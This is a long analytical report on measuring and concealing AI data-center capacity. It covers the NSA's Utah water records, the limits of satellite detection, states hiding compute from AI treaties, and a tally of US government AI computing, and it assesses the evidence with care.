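The hottest months allow a tighter estimate, because a site then has to evaporate water for most of its cooling. An NSA spokesperson said in 2022 that the site had returned 27 per cent of its water to the city or the Jordan River. If it returned the same share in June 2022, evaporating the rest removed about 57 MW of heat. If it returned none that month, evaporation removed 78 MW. Lux Ex Umbra calculated 90 to 95 MW for full power, so these estimates suggest that the site was running at about 60 to 85 per cent of full power. June's water figure is almost double May's, so a longer billing period may have inflated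 it.

An analyst who knew nothing about the cooling would estimate capacity much less accurately. The Kem C. Gardner Policy Institute's *Data Center Growth in Utah and the United States* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that a 100 MW data center uses about 2 million litres of water a day. The table shows the capacity this rule implies for the sites whose water use Grist published, alongside the capacity the institute lists.

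| Site | Gallons in a year | Power by rule of thumb | Listed capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, Bluffdale | 126 million | 65 MW | 54 MW |
| Aligned, West Valley | 80 million | 41 MW | 270 MW |
| Aligned, West Jordan | 47.4 million | 25 MW | 162 MW |
| Meta, Eagle Mountain | 35 million | 18 MW | 200 MW |
| eBay, South Jordan | 19.5 million | 10 MW | 24 MW |
| DataBank, Bluffdale | 7.7 million | 4 MW | 46 MW |
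| Novva, West Jordan | 3 million | 2 MW | 103 MW |

The rule gives exactly the 65 MW that the NSA published, but only by luck. For Novva, which cools its servers with a closed loop and used two-thirds of its water on landscaping, the estimate is more than 60 times too low. Some of the listed buildings may have opened after the water was measured, but that cannot explain errors this large. Meta reported using more than a million megawatt-hours of electricity at Eagle Mountain in 2024, an average of about 114 MW, while the rule gives 18 MW. Jonathan Koomey, who researches the energy use of computing, told Deseret News (2026) that for water use in data centers "averages don't mean anything".

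### Whether the NSA's argument held up

The NSA was right that water and power are linked at a site cooled by evaporation. The Army Corps of Engineers had forecast that Bluffdale would use a million gallons of water a day, enough to remove about 100 MW of heat, which is close to Lux Ex Umbra's figure for the whole site. But that forecast was already public, and so was the 65 MW figure. A rival who wanted to know the site's capacity did not need the monthly bills, which were a less accurate guide than the agency's own announcements.

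The bills did give outsiders a rough idea of how heavily the NSA was using the site, and when. The strongest argument for keeping them secret was that an intelligence service would want to know that a rival's flagship data center was running months late. However, the passages of the agency's letter that Techdirt quotes concern computing power and the volume of intelligence.

That volume could not be estimated from water records. Besides the uncertainty about disks and tape, it depends on what the NSA chooses to keep. Lux Ex Umbra cites an NSA document implying that the agency processed about 10.6 exabytes of internet data a year and reportedly deleted most of it after three days. The same building could hold a few months of all the data or many years of a small selection.

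No harm from the release has become public, though a foreign government that benefited from the figures would be unlikely to disclose it. The political threat to the site came from anger at the NSA's surveillance of Americans. A bill in the Utah legislature to cut off the site's water passed a committee in March 2014 but died soon afterwards, before the city released the figures. TheBlaze (2014) reported on a proposed shut-off again that November, but the city kept supplying the site.

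The NSA seems to have stopped regarding its water use as very sensitive. When Bluffdale released another year of figures in 2022, the agency responded by volunteering how much water it had returned. That number makes the estimate of heat more precise, because it lets analysts separate water that evaporated from water that went down the drain. Meta's water use has had more protection than the NSA's. In 2018 the city of Eagle Mountain agreed to keep the company's monthly use confidential and to alert it whenever someone asked for its records, although Meta publishes annual totals.

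A 2026 Utah law, H.B. 76, requires large new data centers to report their water withdrawals each year, but it excludes the NSA's because it covers only sites that begin operating on or after 1 July 2026. Bluffdale's water bills may also become less useful, because the NSA said in 2022 that it was working to replace evaporative cooling with dry coolers, which need little or no water. The site's water use has hardly changed since then, which could mean that its load is steady, or that its load is growing and the new coolers have offset the extra water use. Electricity records would show which is true, but when MuckRock asked for documents on the site's power use in 2013, the NSA quoted a fee of $264.

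## How large an AI site a state could keep hidden

The NSA kept the work inside the Utah Data Center secret, but it never hid the site. To hide an AI data center, a government would have to keep it out of satellite images, utility records and tallies of chip sales, and rely on everyone who built or ran it to stay silent. Much of the research on whether a state could do this comes from people who study international agreements on AI, since a treaty that limits computing capacity would do little if one party could hide a large data center.

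### What a search of satellite images can find

In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a program that distinguishes data centers from other buildings in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data center in his sample with a capacity above 10 MW but missed four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

Those four were the only sites below 10 MW in the sample. None was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten give the success rate for large sites but not the number tested, and a perfect score on a small sample is weak evidence. If the sample had 20 large sites, a program that misses 14 per cent of such sites on average would still find all 20 about one time in twenty. With 100 large sites, a program that misses 3 per cent would have about the same chance of finding them all.

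If the detection program wrongly flagged one ordinary building in 1,000, a search of a million buildings would produce 1,000 false leads. Testing the program requires data centers whose locations are already known, so a test cannot include any that a government has successfully hidden.

Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with about 10,000 H100e. They explain why smaller sites are harder to recognise, focusing mostly on cooling.

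| Site | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Data centers at least this large, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | 1,325 to 30,000 |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A 10,000 H100e site fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only about 3 per cent of small and medium-sized American commercial buildings have a cooling tower, so an array of towers beside a building of that size stands out. The smallest site in the table fits in a 12-metre shipping container and looks like any other air-conditioned building.

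Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. A data center draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less after closing time. At 10 MW, this pattern narrows the search to data centers, cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories. That can still leave many sites, since American officials have counted 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10 GW. At 0.1 MW, a data center is one of millions of ordinary business customers.

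The limit is on power, and the computing capacity that fits within it is growing. The figure of 10,000 H100e assumes the original H100 servers. Epoch AI projects that Google's Omaha site will have 904,000 H100e on 395 MW in 2028. At that ratio, a 10 MW site would hold about 23,000 H100e.

Analysts who don't systematically search images depend on somebody mentioning the site. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch acknowledging that some data centers will be so obscure that no news report, rumour or existing database mentions them. Epoch was writing about companies, most of which have no particular reason to hide their sites.

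### When the government does not want the site found

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly detect an unconcealed site down to about 10,000 H100e. If a state is actively concealing its sites, they cannot rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

The lower figure is based only on Clymer's test, and the upper one is a judgement. Koopmanschap and Barten list active concealment among the questions that need more research. They add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than open researchers can. Their range is best read as what nobody can currently rule out, not as evidence that a state could hide a site of 100,000 H100e.

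A hidden site is hard to detect partly because the state controls several of the traces. Satellites can photograph any country without its consent, but aircraft and drones need access to its airspace, and monitoring electricity use needs the power company's help. A state could therefore block both kinds of record that settled arguments in Memphis, the utility's statements and the photographs from a chartered plane. Images alone may not be enough even for a large site, as Tarmiya showed.

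In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues at the American think tank RAND and elsewhere treat the search for hidden data centers as a separate task from checking what declared ones are doing. They describe six methods for verifying an agreement. Three use devices in or around AI chips, and the other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies. They class satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements to all six.

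It is unclear how effective whistleblower programmes would be at exposing a hidden site, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Small sites are easier to keep secret in this respect because they need far fewer people than a gigawatt campus.

### What fits inside a hidden site

A site of 100,000 H100e would have 9 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the site with the highest capacity in Epoch's data. It would be smaller than one of the eight buildings at Abilene and a little larger than Horinger. At Colossus 2's ratio of power to computing capacity, it would need about 85 MW of IT power.

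If a laboratory there used a tenth of a year's computation for its final model, as OpenAI did in 2024, that would come to about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 35 per cent utilisation, less than half of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. A hidden site at the top of Koopmanschap and Barten's range could therefore support a serious laboratory, but one with less computing capacity than the largest companies.

Much smaller sites matter for a treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which cap the training compute of a single model, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The next table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach three of these levels at 35 per cent utilisation and 8-bit precision.

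| Hidden site | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100e | 17 days | 5 months | 45 years |
| 10,000 H100e | 2 days | 17 days | 4.5 years |
| 100,000 H100e | 4 hours | 2 days | 5 months |

A search that reliably finds sites above 10,000 H100e would be adequate for a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, because a smaller site would need more than four years to exceed it. The same search would not work for a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, which a site of 1,000 H100e could exceed in under three weeks.

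The largest hidden site that a treaty can tolerate will probably have to shrink over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have taken roughly 1,000 in 2024. The largest sites benefit from the same algorithms, so a hidden project might stay far behind the leaders and still reach abilities that the treaty was meant to prevent.

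### Restricting images and closing records

Governments can also restrict the satellite images available to the public. American companies need a federal licence to operate imaging satellites, so the government can restrict what they sell. The Kyl-Bingaman amendment of 1996 barred them from selling images of Israel sharper than those available from foreign companies. In practice the limit was two metres per pixel until 2020, when regulators lowered it to 0.4 metres. At two metres an analyst can follow the construction of a large building, but counting fans for Epoch's cooling model requires 30 centimetres or better. A limit on resolution would therefore make a site harder to measure long before it prevented anyone from finding it.

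Access to commercial satellite images can also end suddenly. In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's access to images supplied through an American government programme, and restored it within about a week.

Such restrictions bind only the companies of the country that imposes them. The European Sentinel-2 images would remain free, and SatVu, which sells thermal images, is British. SatVu told DataCentreNews UK that a future group of its satellites could pass over a site up to 20 times a day and record heat by day and night. This is a sales claim about satellites that the company has yet to launch, but frequent thermal images would make it harder to run a large site unnoticed. A ban on commercial sales would take away most of the satellite images that journalists, researchers and smaller countries have, but it would not affect a rival government with its own satellites.

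A state that controls its local authorities can close utility and permit records more easily than the NSA could in Utah, where it had no such control. These records mostly help to measure a site that people already know about, so closing them would hide how large the site is and how heavily it runs, but not the building itself.

### Many small sites instead of one large one

A state could also spread its chips across many sites. Training across distant sites is slow because the chips normally exchange results after every step, and long-distance links carry far less data than the cables inside a building. Researchers have reduced this problem by letting each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before combining the results. Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes a Google DeepMind version that needs about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth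 and produces models of similar quality. Clark concludes that developers may eventually build powerful systems from loose federations of computers.

So far the demonstrations have been small. Clark's example, a model that the company Prime Intellect trained in this way, has 10 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-V3. Google does train single models, such as Gemini, across several data centers, but it owns fast links between them.

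Scher and Thiergart think a determined state could hide its chips well enough by spreading them over small sites. In their example, a government spreads 100,000 H100s over 20 sites of 5,000 each. Each site needs about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think a state could probably hide a site of this size. They suppose this might cost 30 per cent more than a single large site, which a government could easily afford.

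The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, argues that other countries would detect very widely distributed training. Scher and Thiergart partly agree in the case of consumer hardware, where they expect that whistleblowers or intelligence services would notice an attempt to pool large numbers of gaming chips.

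Whether splitting a project among many sites helps to hide it depends on how likely a search is to find each one. If each of 20 sites independently has a 1 per cent chance of being found, the state has an 82 per cent chance of keeping them all secret. That falls to 36 per cent if each site's chance is 5 per cent, and to 12 per cent if it is 10 per cent. Splitting therefore helps to keep the whole project secret only if small sites are much harder to find than large ones. Finding one site would directly expose only a twentieth of the chips, but investigators could follow its staff, suppliers and network links to the others. The network links are a weakness in any case, and Harris and Harris's intelligence sources thought them too vulnerable for an American project.

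### Following the chips instead of the buildings

Scher and Thiergart doubt that anyone could find every small site, so they would rather track AI chips from the factory onwards. Fewer than 20 factories need watching, while there are hundreds of data centers above 10 MW. When they wrote, more than 80 per cent of data center electricity went to work other than AI, so inspectors who started from buildings would spend most of their time in data centers that do other work. Some of those run classified government networks, which no state would open to foreign inspectors.

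The simplest way to track chips is to count them in each declared data center and install cameras to make sure that none leave. A more advanced method would have each chip prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 km of the server. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers, because anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

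Chip tracking has to begin early because chips are hard to find once they have been sold. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million H100e have no traceable owner. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing capacity. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. If the median is right, smugglers brought in enough chips for six sites of 100,000 H100e despite American efforts to stop them.

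Those controls relied on sellers and customs officers, without inspectors in the factories or cameras in the data centers, so they are a poor test of full tracking. Older chips also matter less over time. If the world's stock continued to triple every year, chips sold before tracking began would make up a third of it after one year and a ninth after two.

Even perfect tracking of chips would not show what a government does with them at a site it controls. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities because inspectors would have trouble getting in. Tracking also does not identify who uses rented chips. ChinaTalk argues that estimates of China's computing capacity vary so widely that the US government should look inside cloud companies' operations, for instance by requiring them to know who their customers are.

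### A model of a covert project

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has tried to quantify what a cheating state could achieve. Its *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to audit each other's data centers and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

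The AI Futures Project's supplement on covert projects estimates how much AI computing capacity China could hide in the year before such an agreement starts. As quoted in a reader's comment on the project's *Plan A*, it gives an 80 per cent interval of 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's capacity for what a competent effort could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. In the scenario the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the range would be 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. Readers cite a median of 1.5 million. The AI Futures Project replied that this figure does not allow for the chance of later detection, and the scenario itself gives the covert project about 500,000.

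Even a small share of a very large chip stock is a lot of chips. The AI Futures Project's median estimate of how many chips could go unaccounted for is larger than Colossus 2 and 15 times Koopmanschap and Barten's upper figure for what a search might overlook at one site. The two estimates don't contradict each other, because a covert project could use many sites.

In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, puts the hidden share at 1.5 per cent and says that the two governments could locate the rest. That is far more than open analysts have managed, since Epoch's data tie about 78 per cent of the chips sold by the end of 2025 to seven companies. The governments in the scenario can use the customer records of Nvidia and TSMC, which might close much of the gap. However, Epoch's median estimate for smuggling is 660,000 H100e, about 3 per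 cent of all the capacity sold by the end of 2025 and twice the share that Alexander treats as hidden.

The AI Futures Project argues that a covert project of this size would be slow. It estimates that with a tenth of the computing capacity, an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, would take six times as long, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. If the same ratio held for a second tenfold cut, a project with a hundredth of the capacity would take 36 times as long, with a range of 12 to 64. Alexander reports that this would be more than a decade.

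This estimate assumes that progress depends heavily on the number of chips. Readers objected that a covert project could use better algorithms, either its own or copied from the open projects. One pointed out that, by a common estimate, the human brain does about a thousand trillion operations a second, so 1.5 million H100e could in principle run more than a million brains. The AI Futures Project replied that its plan deliberately restricts progress in algorithms and lets the open projects grow by adding chips, a method that a covert project cannot copy. If the restriction failed, the decade of safety would shrink by an unknown amount. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it still has "substantial uncertainty".

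### Whether secrecy is feasible

*The Manhattan Trap*, a paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that a project to build superintelligence would need to be so large that it could hardly stay secret. Harris and Harris heard the same from everyone they asked. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, and others think a determined state could keep one secret. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expects that the American and Chinese governments could both build covert projects with more computing capacity and knowledge than anyone outside government has.

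Considering a project's size settles some of this disagreement. Berg and Ho's national project would need about 18 GW at full draw, and no proposal for hiding chips comes near that. A project of a million H100e would need either one site as large as the largest in the world or at least ten sites of the largest size that Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hiding. At 100,000 H100e, nobody has strong evidence against Patel's view.

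Time matters as much as size, because a state does not need permanent secrecy if it can finish before anyone acts. Colossus 1 was running little more than four months after the first visible construction, and a large training run takes a few months more. A big project could therefore succeed if it stayed secret for a year, but it would leave the most traces during that year. A small project would leave few traces, but by the AI Futures Project's estimate it would have to stay hidden for more than a decade, while staff and governments changed and satellites and chip tracking improved. A state that rented capacity in commercial data centers would avoid both problems, because there would be no hidden building to find.

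## The US government's own AI computing: what is announced and what can be counted

As of December 2026 the United States has not announced a state AGI project, and no public evidence points to a secret one. The government does own and rent computers for AI. It publishes chip counts for those scientists use, but outsiders have at most a figure for power for the capacity that may be used for classified work.

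### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". The name comes from an executive order of 29 September that told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows (Eastern Eye, *Trump's AI power move*).

Trump had earlier spoken of an AI force modelled on the Space Force, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The Space Force is a military branch with its own budget and staff. The new body is a task force led by people who already have other jobs, including the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

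None of the Super Intelligence Force's reported tasks involves building or buying computers, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that it will not work as an AI research laboratory. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* summarises the force's charter, as the *Wall Street Journal* reported it. The force will review the risks of AI and how agencies report hacks and other incidents, and recommend improvements under existing legal powers. It has 120 days to produce a report, which would be due around the start of February 2027.

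New vocabulary such as "super intelligence" will mislead anyone who searches government documents for signs of an AGI project. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), for example, is about research grants for using AI in science.

### The Energy Department's supercomputers

Those grants belong to the Genesis Mission, the closest thing the United States has to a state AI programme, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. Its head, Darío Gil, wants to double the productivity of the country's $1 trillion in annual research spending within a decade. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that the first year produced 297 projects and $2.5 billion in computing and technology from partners. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek used to price its training run, $2.5 billion would pay for about 143,000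 chips for a year. The true number must be lower because the sum also covers technology other than computing.

The mission's largest machines will be at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) lists 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for a system called Solstice and 10,000 for a smaller one called Equinox. It gives a delivery date of 2026 for Equinox but none for Solstice. According to gentic.news, an Nvidia vice president said in May 2026 that Equinox was "being stood up now" and spoke of Solstice in the future tense.

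If the chips are like those at Abilene, Solstice will have about 250,000 H100e and need about 209 MW of IT power, as much as two of Abilene's eight buildings. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* gives an advertised speed of 2,200 "AI exaflops" for the two systems together and warns readers not to take the number at face value. That is 20 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip, four times the 8-bit speed that Epoch uses for Abilene, so it must describe less precise arithmetic under favourable conditions. An analyst who mistook it for 8-bit speed would credit Argonne with 1.1 million H100e, about the same as Colossus 2.

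Even at its real size, Solstice could train a leading model. All 100,000 chips working for 90 days at 35 per cent utilisation would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly three times Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. At 15 per cent they would still slightly exceed that estimate. The department says that researchers will use the Argonne systems to train "frontier models" for open science, so Solstice differs from a state AGI project mostly in its purpose and in how scientists will share it, neither of which outsiders could check from the hardware.

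One Genesis machine, Lux, opened at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee in mid-November 2026, although Oak Ridge had planned for early in the year. Neither of the companies that built it gives a chip count. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* estimates one from Oak Ridge's page for users, which lists more than 4,000 AMD chips and a peak of 317 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at high precision. AMD rates each chip at 78.6 × 10¹², so Lux has about 4,030 of them. Its peak 8-bit speed equals about 10,000 H100e.

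Oak Ridge also publishes how it divides Lux's time, which companies rarely do. Lux provides 3.5 million node-hours a year, where a node is a server with eight chips. Half go to the Genesis Mission, and Oak Ridge sells the rest. The smallest purchase is 175,000 node-hours per six months, a tenth of the machine, so at most five customers, including AMD, can share the half that is sold. Oak Ridge has a practical reason to publish these details, because scientists need to know what is in a machine before they can apply for time on it.

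### Amazon's classified regions

The largest single figure comes from a contractor, Amazon, which announced in 2025 that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for government customers and break ground in 2026. The plan would add nearly 1.3 GW to GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for sensitive but unclassified work, and to its separate cloud regions for Secret and Top Secret data.

Amazon's figures of 1.3 GW and "up to $50 billion" are roughly consistent. At Epoch's $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, 1.3 GW would cost $49 billion. At $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, it would cost $39 billion, so Amazon probably means IT power. This is only a rough check, because $50 billion is a ceiling, and Amazon may pay less than other companies for its own chips and more for secure buildings.

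Computing capacity depends on the mix of chips. A supply of 1.3 GW would support about 1.0 million H100e at the computing capacity per gigawatt of Amazon's New Carlisle campus, and about 1.6 million at Abilene's.

Amazon gives one total for all three parts, so 1.3 GW is only an upper limit on the classified capacity. Satellite images would not help divide the total, because a Top Secret data center needs the same substations and cooling as an unclassified one.

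### Ypsilanti Township

Outsiders know much more about a far smaller project in Michigan. In December 2024 the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, announced plans for a $1.25 billion computing center. In August 2026 they chose a site in Ypsilanti Township, and on 19 November the university's governing board voted 7–1 to go ahead, with up to $785 million for construction. Allnutt (2026) reports in *'We don't want your community benefits'* that township officials will use every legal means to stop it.

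The University of Michigan says that the research computing center in Ypsilanti Township will draw about 50 MW at first and at most 100 MW later. Los Alamos will have a 240,000-square-foot building, partly for classified research, and the university will have a building of about 50,000 square feet. Michigan Public's *U-M Regents approve "research computing center" in Ypsilanti Township* (2026) reports that Los Alamos will use about 90 per cent of the computing capacity. Classified research can therefore use no more than about 90 MW.

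Much of this detail became public because people objected to the project, but it did not come from planning files. Public universities in Michigan do not need local approval for what they build (Michigan Public, *University of Michigan chooses site for controversial "computing center" near Ypsilanti*, 2026). In January 2026 the township's attorney complained to the broadcaster WXYZ that the university and Los Alamos "will not give us their plans" (*Rep. Dingell, residents express concern after Ypsilanti data center open house*).

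At an open house that month, a deputy director of Los Alamos reportedly said that the site would have two computers needing 55 MW. According to Defense Daily's *Proposed UMich Data Center Would Support Los Alamos Nuclear Weapons Research*, he also said that weapons research would be a big part of its work. In July the university's president, Domenico Grasso, and the director of Los Alamos replied in writing to 21 questions from the local member of Congress, Debbie Dingell. Their letter, Grasso (2026), gives the 50 MW and 100 MW figures. In it they also concede that "it would be reasonable to assume" that computing paid for by Los Alamos contributes to nuclear security.

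The statements do not all agree. The university tells worried neighbours that sensitive information should be handled in specialised federal facilities, not on university research sites, but the same page lists classified research among the center's uses. The university also says that Los Alamos will contribute $300 million, almost a quarter of the budget. However, *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"* (Giella, 2026) quotes a letter in which Grasso said that Los Alamos had not committed any funds. Both could be true if the laboratory still has to sign a separate agreement, but then the money is not certain.

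The sources also differ on the building's size. WEMU's *U-M Board of Regents votes to proceed* (2026) gives about 150,000 square feet, about half of the university's total of 290,000. It also gives a cost of $450 million for the first phase, so the smaller area may belong to that phase alone. The power figures support this, since 50 MW in 150,000 square feet and 100 MW in 290,000 both come to about 340 watts per square foot. WEMU puts the opening in autumn 2031, while the university's page gives 2030.

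Nobody can give a chip count yet. At Epoch's $12 million per megawatt, $785 million would pay for the land, buildings and utility works of a site with 65 MW of IT power, close to the 71 to 83 MW that a 100 MW facility would have. The remaining $465 million would buy AI servers and networks for only about 18 MW. Unless the budget grows, the center will open mostly empty or with cheaper machines. Los Alamos says it has not settled or budgeted its long-term plans "beyond the next machine". If the site were filled with chips like Abilene's, it would have 90,000 to 100,000 H100e.

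Koopmanschap and Barten think that is about the most a state might be able to hide at one site. Once Ypsilanti opens, though, some of the usual traces will be poor guides to its size. The university is considering a closed cooling loop instead of evaporation, which would make water records nearly useless. It will install backup generators for only 10 per cent of the load, so a power estimate based on their air permit would be too low by a factor of ten. The best guide will be the new substation, because it will supply only this site.

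### Federal land and ordinary towns

The government is also offering its own land to companies that build AI data centers. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four sites. Two of them, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Paducah in Kentucky, once had uranium diffusion plants. That autumn the Air Force invited companies to lease land on five bases. These offers are weak evidence of how much computing the government itself has, because a company that leased a plot could fill its data center with private customers.

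Projects on federal land leave fewer local records. Town zoning rules generally do not bind the federal government there, so no council has to hold a hearing, and there may be no building permit for a reporter to request. Air permits may still be available, because the Clean Air Act makes federal facilities follow state permit rules, though the President can exempt a facility if he finds that the country's paramount interest requires it. Large federal projects also need an environmental review, but one of the executive orders behind the Argonne partnership aims to speed up such reviews for data centers. An outside utility may also have records if a base buys water or electricity from it, as the NSA did in Utah.

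A contractor that builds on private land in an ordinary town has to file much the same papers as xAI did in Memphis. Those papers would show the size of the site and name its owner but not the customer, so the government's role may not appear in them. At a military base, an outsider can guess the customer but may find few documents on the site's size. Ypsilanti is unusual because the government's role was public from the start and the university needed votes from its own board, a $100 million state grant and some goodwill from its neighbours.

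### How the total compares with private sites

Most of the estimates in this table are official numbers converted using the ratios at Abilene, so they are not separate measurements. The exception is the chip count for Lux.

| Site or programme | Official or company figure | Outside estimate | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux, Oak Ridge | Over 4,000 chips, open since November 2026 | 4,030 chips, 10,000 H100e | Most buyers of the paid half |
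| Equinox, Argonne | 10,000 chips, due in 2026 | 25,000 H100e, 21 MW | Division of time among users |
| Solstice, Argonne | 100,000 chips | 250,000 H100e, 209 MW | Opening date, division of time |
| Computing from Genesis partners | $2.5 billion, including other technology | Under 143,000 chips for a year | Share that is computing |
| Amazon's government regions | Nearly 1.3 GW, up to $50 billion | 1.0–1.6 million H100e | Locations, chips, classified share |
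| Ypsilanti | 50 MW, later 100 MW | 90,000–100,000 H100e | Chips, amount of weapons work |
| Private data centers on federal land | Four Energy Department sites, five air bases | None | Size, tenants, any government use |

The three Genesis machines, Amazon's regions and Ypsilanti add up to about 1.6 GW of IT power, roughly 55 per cent more than New Carlisle, the largest private site. Their computing capacity is between 1.4 and 2.0 million H100e, compared with 1.1 million at Colossus 2. These totals exclude the NSA's computers, two machines announced for Los Alamos in October 2025, and the chips that Oracle lends to the Energy Department.

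The comparison makes the government's capacity look larger than it is, because almost all of it is still planned, while New Carlisle and Colossus 2 are running. Lux has less than 1 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Solstice and Equinox would bring the Energy Department to about a quarter, but the largest private sites will have grown by the time Solstice opens.

The whole announced total is also only 5 to 7 per cent of the 27 million H100e in Berg and Ho's national project.

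## What publishing a state project's scale would cost and add

The American government already publishes chip counts or power figures for some of its AI computers, including those planned for Argonne and Ypsilanti. Publishing the scale of a state AGI project would be a bigger step. The argument for it is that rival governments can see the project's buildings and power supply from outside, and their intelligence services know more about it than the public does. On this argument, secrecy about scale mainly keeps the country's own legislature and citizens uninformed, so a government gives up little by publishing.

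### What rivals know and officials don't

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, strongly support the claim about visibility. They write that if an American project gathered AI chips in a desert compound, rivals could easily observe it by satellite. They also think satellite images would easily reveal any undeclared data center, which goes beyond the evidence from image searches. Images would miss capacity that a state rents in commercial data centers, and perhaps a concealed site of up to about 100,000 H100e. An official total that included both would give rivals information they could not get from satellites.

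Harris and Harris think that foreign intelligence services see much more than buildings. They believe that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI laboratories, and that China may know more about OpenAI's newest work than the US government does. One reason the government may know less is that American agencies are not free to spy on American companies. A former researcher told them that laboratories try to stop staff from talking to officials. Most of this evidence comes from unnamed interviewees, so readers cannot check it.

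In one of their examples, Energy Department officials told Harris and Harris in December 2024 that nobody could assemble more than 1 GW of power in one place within the next couple of years. Colossus 2 seems to have passed 1 GW of facility power about a year and a half later, using gas turbines. They suspect the officials had considered only low-carbon sources. Whatever the reason, the department that Harris and Harris would put in charge of a national project had misjudged how fast a private company could build.

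Foreign intelligence services would probably know the scale of a large project, but they sometimes make mistakes, as American analysts did over Tarmiya and the Soviet centrifuges. A rival that had made a similar mistake about an AGI project would learn a lot from an official figure.

A government that keeps its project's scale secret can still brief legislators in confidence. However, they cannot then ask an independent engineer whether the figure makes sense, and citizens are told nothing. The forum post *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* raises the same worry about companies, fearing that one could use AI to speed up its own research enormously while shutting everyone outside out of the decisions. Its author accepts that foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out anyway.

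Most proposals for a secret project aim to protect methods and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Aschenbrenner predicts in *Situational Awareness* that a government project will be working in a SCIF, a sealed facility for classified information, by 2027 or 2028. But Congress could hardly spend the trillions he expects without revealing the project's rough size. For *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, Tschirhart and Stockton (2025) interviewed Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study on protecting model weights. Nevo thinks an AI Manhattan Project would need the highest level of security, but only for the small groups that work directly with the most advanced models. Los Alamos did not appear on any map, but a government could follow Nevo's advice and still publish how much power its project uses.

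### What each figure would reveal

The value of an official figure to a rival or an overseer depends on which figure the government publishes.

| Figure | What outsiders can estimate already | What it would give a rival | What it would give an overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site locations | Large new campuses, but not rented space | Which sites belong to the project | A list of places to inspect |
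| Power capacity | Usually within a factor of 1.4 | The exact size | A check on spending and electricity demand |
| Chip types | Often known from suppliers, unless the state designs its own | Computing capacity per megawatt | Whether the money bought current hardware |
| Total chips | World totals, but not the government's share | The government's share | The project's size beside private laboratories |
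| Share used for training | Almost nothing | The likely size of the next model | Whether the project is following its mandate |
| Planned expansion | Permits, cleared land and equipment orders | Earlier warning | A chance to object before the money is spent |
| Spending on computing | About $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power | Little beyond the power figure | The basis for a budget |

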